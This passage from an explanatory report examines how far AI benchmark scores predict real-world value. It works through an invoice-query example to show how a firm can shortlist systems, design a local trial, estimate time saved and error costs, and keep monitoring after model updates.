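| Bean and colleagues | 3 | 1,298 members of the public, ten scenarios | Medical exam questions | Largely uncorrelated |
| Hua | One suspension, five upgrades | 297 and 1,208 developers | SWE-Bench Pro | No significant change in merges |

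None of these studies compares users' gains with scores on a current general-capability suite such as the Intelligence Index, and only one found that gains rise with benchmark scores. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.67 between its own occupation-level benchmarks and GDPval scores for the same occupations, but both are run without users.

Seven or even 13 models are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. If scores and gains correlated at 0.6 across seven models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. With 13 models, the range would be about 0.1 to 0.9. The studies give reason to expect that much better models will save people more time on many tasks. But a buyer can't use them to convert five more points on an index into hours saved, and they don't show whether a lead of a few points among current models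 helps the people who use them.

### What adoption and profit surveys can show

Surveys so far show moderate use of AI and limited financial results, although high benchmark scores might lead one to expect an obvious effect in company accounts. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

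The benchmark scores could still be accurate despite these figures, because a company gets nothing from a capable model that its staff don't use. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* uses two sets of predictions to compare the tasks on which AI could save time with the tasks for which people use Claude. In every major group of occupations, the share of tasks on which AI was predicted to save time was larger than the share with significant use. The predictions could be too optimistic, and people may use other systems, but part of the gap is probably work that nobody has yet tried to do with AI.

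Even a useful system can have a small effect on a whole company. Suppose that 16% of employees use AI every day, that they use it for a quarter of their work, and that it saves them 20% of the time on that part. The saving is

$$0.16 \times 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.8\%$$

of the company's working time. If wages are half of its costs, that is worth at most 0.4% of costs, before it pays for the AI, the training and the time spent checking. An executive would have trouble distinguishing this from an ordinary good or bad year. The saving reaches the accounts only if the company sells more or spends less on labour as a result. Employees may instead do more careful work or go home earlier, and competition may force the company to pass the saving on to customers.

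The question about profit is also crude. A company that made an extra $100,000 from AI one year and $10 million the next would count the same in both years. A flat 37% therefore means that the benefits hadn't spread to a larger share of companies, but we can infer little from it about how large they were.

Reorganisation also takes time. Penda had to redesign its software, speed up its system, change when officers wrote their notes and coach them individually before the tool made much difference. A company that buys subscriptions and changes nothing else could easily see no return from the same model.

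But slow adoption is not evidence that the systems are good either. Some companies may have tried AI on their own work, found it unreliable and stopped, and a survey that counts only current users would group them with companies that never tried it. Benchmark scores may predict practical performance well while companies are slow to change, or the scores may overstate what the systems can do. The adoption figures are consistent with both.

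Economists who use trials to estimate economy-wide gains have to make their own assumptions about adoption. Merali used the translation experiment to estimate that larger models could raise US productivity by at least 6.9% over a decade. A year later, Merali used the experiment with consultants, analysts and managers to put the figure at about 20%, provided that running the models stays cheap.

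## From a suite score to a decision about one use

Suppose a firm's clerks answer customers' queries about invoices, such as why a bill is higher than the quote, and the firm wonders whether an AI system could draft the replies. Suite results can help the firm drop weak candidates, notice missing abilities and form a rough idea of what a trial will show. It still needs the trial, because whether the system saves money depends mostly on the firm's own queries, records and staff.

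### Making a shortlist

Suite scores are much better at separating strong systems from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish between them. Among the top thirty, none of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries differed by more than chance could explain. The thirty entries form only two or three groups, depending on the statistical rule.

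The systems in a group may differ in quality, but 500 tasks are too few to show which are better. A buyer can reasonably choose within the top group by price, speed or contract terms, and ignore whether a system came second or sixth.

Component scores are more useful than the total for finding missing abilities. If customers attach photographs of invoices, a model that can't process images is unsuitable however well it does elsewhere. The Intelligence Index is in English, so it may also miss weaknesses in other languages. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for use in German public bodies, with ten German-language datasets covering work such as summarising documents and answering questions. No model led on every criterion, and size was a poor guide to quality. They had noticed that public bodies often chose a model because of media coverage, or on the assumption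 that a German provider's model would be better at German.

Scores on similar tasks can also set expectations. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, the best score on AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows in business software, was 78%. A firm planning similar work should expect a noticeable share of failures and allow time for checking. If a system scores 99% in the firm's own trial, the firm should first check whether the cases were too easy or the grading too lenient.

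### Indices for particular professions

Artificial Analysis publishes six indices for particular fields, including finance, law and healthcare. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights in each index reflect how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks, and draw on a taxonomy of work activities similar to O*NET, the American occupational database. The table compares three of these indices with the general index.

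| Component | General index | Finance & Accounting | Strategy & Ops | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | 15% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 10% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Not guessing (AA-Omniscience) | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Reasoning (HLE-Diamond) | 10% | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 5% | 10% | 35% | 5% |
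| Long documents (GDP.pdf) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Coding and science tests | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the general index measures coding and science, which an accounts office hardly needs. The finance index fixes this by dropping both, and it triples the weight on not guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 48 percentage points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this gave it only 2.4 points on the general index. An equally large difference on finance questions would give it 7.2 points on the finance index.

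The index with the most obvious name may not be the closest match for a job. For example, a finance department handles invoice queries, but answering them is largely customer support. AutomationBench-AA, which includes both finance and support workflows, makes up 35% of the Strategy & Ops index but only 10% of the finance index, so the Strategy & Ops index may be the closer match.

If no test in a suite covers a kind of task, such as invoice queries, reweighting the scores can't add it. AA-Briefcase, which appears in all six indices, has 91 tasks in four simulated projects. Doubling its weight makes those projects count for more but doesn't add any new ones. To cover new work, Artificial Analysis has to add a test, as it did with a set of questions on long patient records in the healthcare index. It also runs a legal drafting test, Harvey LAB-AA, that isn't part of the legal index, so a law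 firm should look up that result separately.

The weights also measure a task's frequency rather than its importance. A clerk may change a supplier's bank details only once a month, but one mistake there could cost more than all the other errors that month. The weights describe a whole profession, and a particular firm may do very little of that profession's typical work. They also change between versions. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes* describes an earlier version in which reasoning made up 20% of the finance index and agentic work drew on two tests instead of one.

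For invoice queries, the firm may learn more from the finance and support tasks in AutomationBench-AA than from any of the six totals. But in those tasks the software is simulated, the model gets one attempt at each task, and no clerk checks the result.

### Local tests that disagreed with public rankings

A buyer who relies on public benchmark scores could reject a useful model. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, a study of health records from South Asia, reports that ChatGPT did comparatively well on the local records but consistently worse than specialised medical models on public benchmarks. The researchers attribute much of the weaker benchmark performance to grading. The public tests required the exact wording or boundaries of a medical term, so a clinically reasonable answer in other words could lose marks. A hospital that needed readable summaries might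 have rejected ChatGPT for a fault that didn't matter to it, while one that needed exact extraction would have had good reason to take the public scores seriously.

According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the company behind the code editor Cursor built its own test after finding that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to models. The tasks come from its engineers' real sessions, including one in which the engineer pastes in an error report with the single word "fix". Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Anthropic's small Haiku model could sometimes match or beat GPT-5 on public benchmarks, whereas the internal test separated models that developers experienced as clearly different. Its rankings also followed the company's measures of user outcomes more closely. This is the company's own account and gives no correlation figures, but other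 firms can copy the method.

NIST (2025) tested whole applications in a pilot of its ARIA programme and found that a fixed script of prompts made one look riskier than it was in realistic use and another look safer. Expert annotators judged conversations from the script and from people using the applications in realistic settings. NIST converted their judgments into risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the script and 3.56 in realistic use, while a travel planner scored 0.72 and 3.06. The scripts had only eight prompts for meals and five for travel, and NIST presents the scores as examples, so the size of the gaps means little. Still, a firm that relied only on a dozen test prompts of its own could be misled in the same way.

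### What a drafted reply is worth

Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to answer an invoice query alone and 15 minutes to check an AI draft. The clerk accepts 70% of drafts as right and redoes the other 30% from scratch. The expected saving per query is

$$60 - 15 - 0.3 \times 60 = 27 \text{ minutes}$$

before the firm pays for the system. Now suppose that 3% of all replies go out with an error that the clerk didn't notice, and that each such error costs ten hours to put right. That takes away another $0.03 \times 600 = 18$ minutes, so the saving falls to 9.

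In general, the saving is

$$S = qH - R - uC$$

with the quantities in the table.

| Quantity | In the example | What a suite can supply | Where the firm can get its own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$: time a clerk needs alone | 60 minutes | Usually nothing | Timing the present method |
| $R$: time to check a draft | 15 minutes | Usually nothing | Timing clerks with the system |
| $q$: share of drafts the clerk accepts | 70% | A rough guess from similar tasks | A local trial |
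| $u$: share of replies with an unnoticed error | 3% | A warning, from hallucination rates | A second check of finished replies |
| $C$: cost of such an error | 10 hours | Nothing | Records of past mistakes |

GDPval is an exception for the first two quantities, because OpenAI published average times for doing and checking its tasks. But those tasks took professionals several hours, so the times don't apply to a one-hour invoice query.

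The share of unnoticed errors matters most here, but suites help to estimate only the share of accepted drafts. If a better model raised the share of accepted drafts by five points, the firm would save three more minutes per query, but a half-point rise in the share of unnoticed errors would undo that gain. At 4.5%, unnoticed errors would cancel the whole saving. A model that writes more convincing replies could have more drafts accepted and more errors missed, and a benchmark of correct answers wouldn't show the increase in missed errors.

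More careful checking might help more than a better model. If clerks spent 20 minutes checking each draft instead of 15, and this cut unnoticed errors from 3% to 1%, the time saved would rise from 9 minutes to 16.

The example also assumes that clerks working alone never send out a mistake. If 2% of their replies contain one, the system adds only one percentage point to the error rate, which reduces the time saved by 6 minutes instead of 18. The saving is then 21 minutes, although the system's own error rate is unchanged. The firm can't know which case applies without measuring its present error rate.

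### Designing the trial

Official guidance increasingly tells organisations to test for their own purposes. NIST's announcement of its January draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that benchmarks are useful when time or expertise is short but "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". In August the agency published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) For the invoice firm, a goal might be to save at least ten minutes per query without sending out more wrong answers. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies, is narrower in scope and does not cover how to build one's own evaluation or interpret the results.

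The firm should start with a random sample of past queries. If managers pick the queries, they will probably choose clear ones and leave out those where the customer forgot to say which invoice was wrong. The firm should give the agent the records as they stood when each query arrived. Otherwise the agent may find the clerk's reply in the files and copy it.

The firm must hold back some of the cases while it adjusts the system's instructions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares each team's best public score in a contest for industrial AI agents with its score on hidden tasks. In planning, the average fell from 54.0 on the public tasks to 42.7 on the hidden ones. In execution, it barely changed, from 54.6 to 53.2, but a team's public score did not predict its hidden score. A firm that tried twenty versions of its instructions on the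 same 100 queries and kept the best could be misled just as easily.

The trial also has to use the same harness and staff that the firm will use afterwards. In the SWE-bench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on its harness. Liu and colleagues also found pairs of harnesses whose ranking reversed when the model changed, so a firm can't test the model in one product and adjust the score for another. They warn that these comparisons are observational, since different teams built the systems.

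Past queries can show how often the drafts are right, but the firm can't time the checking until clerks use the system. In a second stage, the firm could randomly assign each incoming query to a clerk using the system or to one using the usual method. A reviewer would then check the finished replies without knowing which method the clerk had used. Comparing the two groups would measure the firm's gain from the system, taking into account the errors clerks make without it.

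Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, organise such trials around four kinds of validity from social science, plus a principle of transparency and repeatability. For the invoice firm, the four kinds come down to practical questions:

- Are there enough queries to distinguish a real difference from luck?
- Did the system cause the difference, or did the better clerks get it?
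- Does "time saved" include the time spent correcting mistakes later?
- Would the result hold in December, when customers send more complicated queries?

NIST is also drafting guidance for this kind of study. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released in November, covers how to measure uplift, the difference an AI system makes to what people can do. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

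The firm should also run each query about five times, because a single run can hide unreliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective alongside accuracy. However, repeating queries is not a substitute for testing more of them.

After a trial of 100 queries, uncertainty about the error rate would affect the estimated saving much more than uncertainty about the acceptance rate. If clerks accept 70 drafts, the true share is probably between about 61% and 79%, which moves the saving by five or six minutes either way. But if the reviewer finds three unnoticed errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. With the other figures unchanged, the firm might be saving 23 minutes per query or losing 24. It would need more than 1,000 queries to estimate an error rate of 3% to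 within one percentage point.

Comparing two systems also takes a large sample. If one system gets about 75% of cases right and each system handles a separate set of 100, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 17 points or more. Giving both systems the same queries makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose that on 20 of 100 shared queries, one system is right and the other is wrong. If one system is right on 15 of these and the other on 5, chance is an unlikely explanation. A split of 14 to 6 is weaker evidence of a difference, so the firm should probably buy the cheaper system.

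### Failures too rare for a trial to find

Finding no failures in 100 cases doesn't show that failures are negligible. If each case independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

so the true failure rate could still be about 3%. For the invoice firm, this means that a trial with no unnoticed errors at all is compatible with a saving of 27 minutes and with a saving of 9. The upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ cases, so the firm would need about 3,000 clean cases to bring it down to one in a thousand.

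A trial on a small random sample of queries can miss failures that are rare but expensive. Suppose that one query in 1,000 is a forged request to change a supplier's bank details, and that a successful forgery costs $100,000. A random sample of 100 queries would contain no forgeries about 90% of the time, so the trial would probably provide no evidence about how the system handles them.

The firm can get better evidence by planting forgeries. If the system and its clerk let 5 out of 50 through, the estimated success rate is 10%, and the expected loss is

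$$0.001 \times 0.10 \times \$100{,}000 = \$10 \text{ per query}$$

If a clerk costs $30 an hour, saving 27 minutes is worth $13.50, and fraud would use up most of that. Saving 9 minutes is worth $4.50, so the firm would lose money. These planted cases are a simple form of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Testers can still miss a trick, and real forgers will adapt.

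It is often safer to make the costly failure impossible. If the system has no permission to change bank details, and a second employee must phone the supplier before anyone changes them, a forged email can fool the model without losing the firm money. The firm can check this by inspecting permissions and testing the controls, which takes far fewer than 3,000 cases. Reports of incidents at other companies can also help the firm decide which failures to guard against.

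### When the model changes

A trial measures one configuration of a system, and providers change their systems often. In the SWE-bench results, one harness appears three times with the same model, on different dates. It solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, so updating the harness alone may make a large difference. The firm should rerun its held-back cases whenever the model, harness or instructions change, or when its own business changes, such as when it adopts a new billing system.

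The average shows only part of the effect of an update. If the number of correct drafts rises from 70 to 74, the new version may have corrected 12 drafts and introduced errors into 8 that were previously right. Clerks who had learned to trust the system on those kinds of query would check them least carefully. The firm therefore needs to compare the two versions query by query, and to time the clerks again if the drafts look different.

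Even if the system isn't updated, the work it is used for can come to differ from the work in the trial. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings and can't account for real-world conditions, so testing has to continue while the system is in use. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they list how often to monitor as an open question.

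The invoice firm could have a second person check 20 randomly chosen replies every week. That would give it more than 1,000 checked replies in a year, enough to estimate the rate of unnoticed errors, which its trial could barely measure. But if the provider replaces the model every three months, only about 260 of those replies will come from each version.
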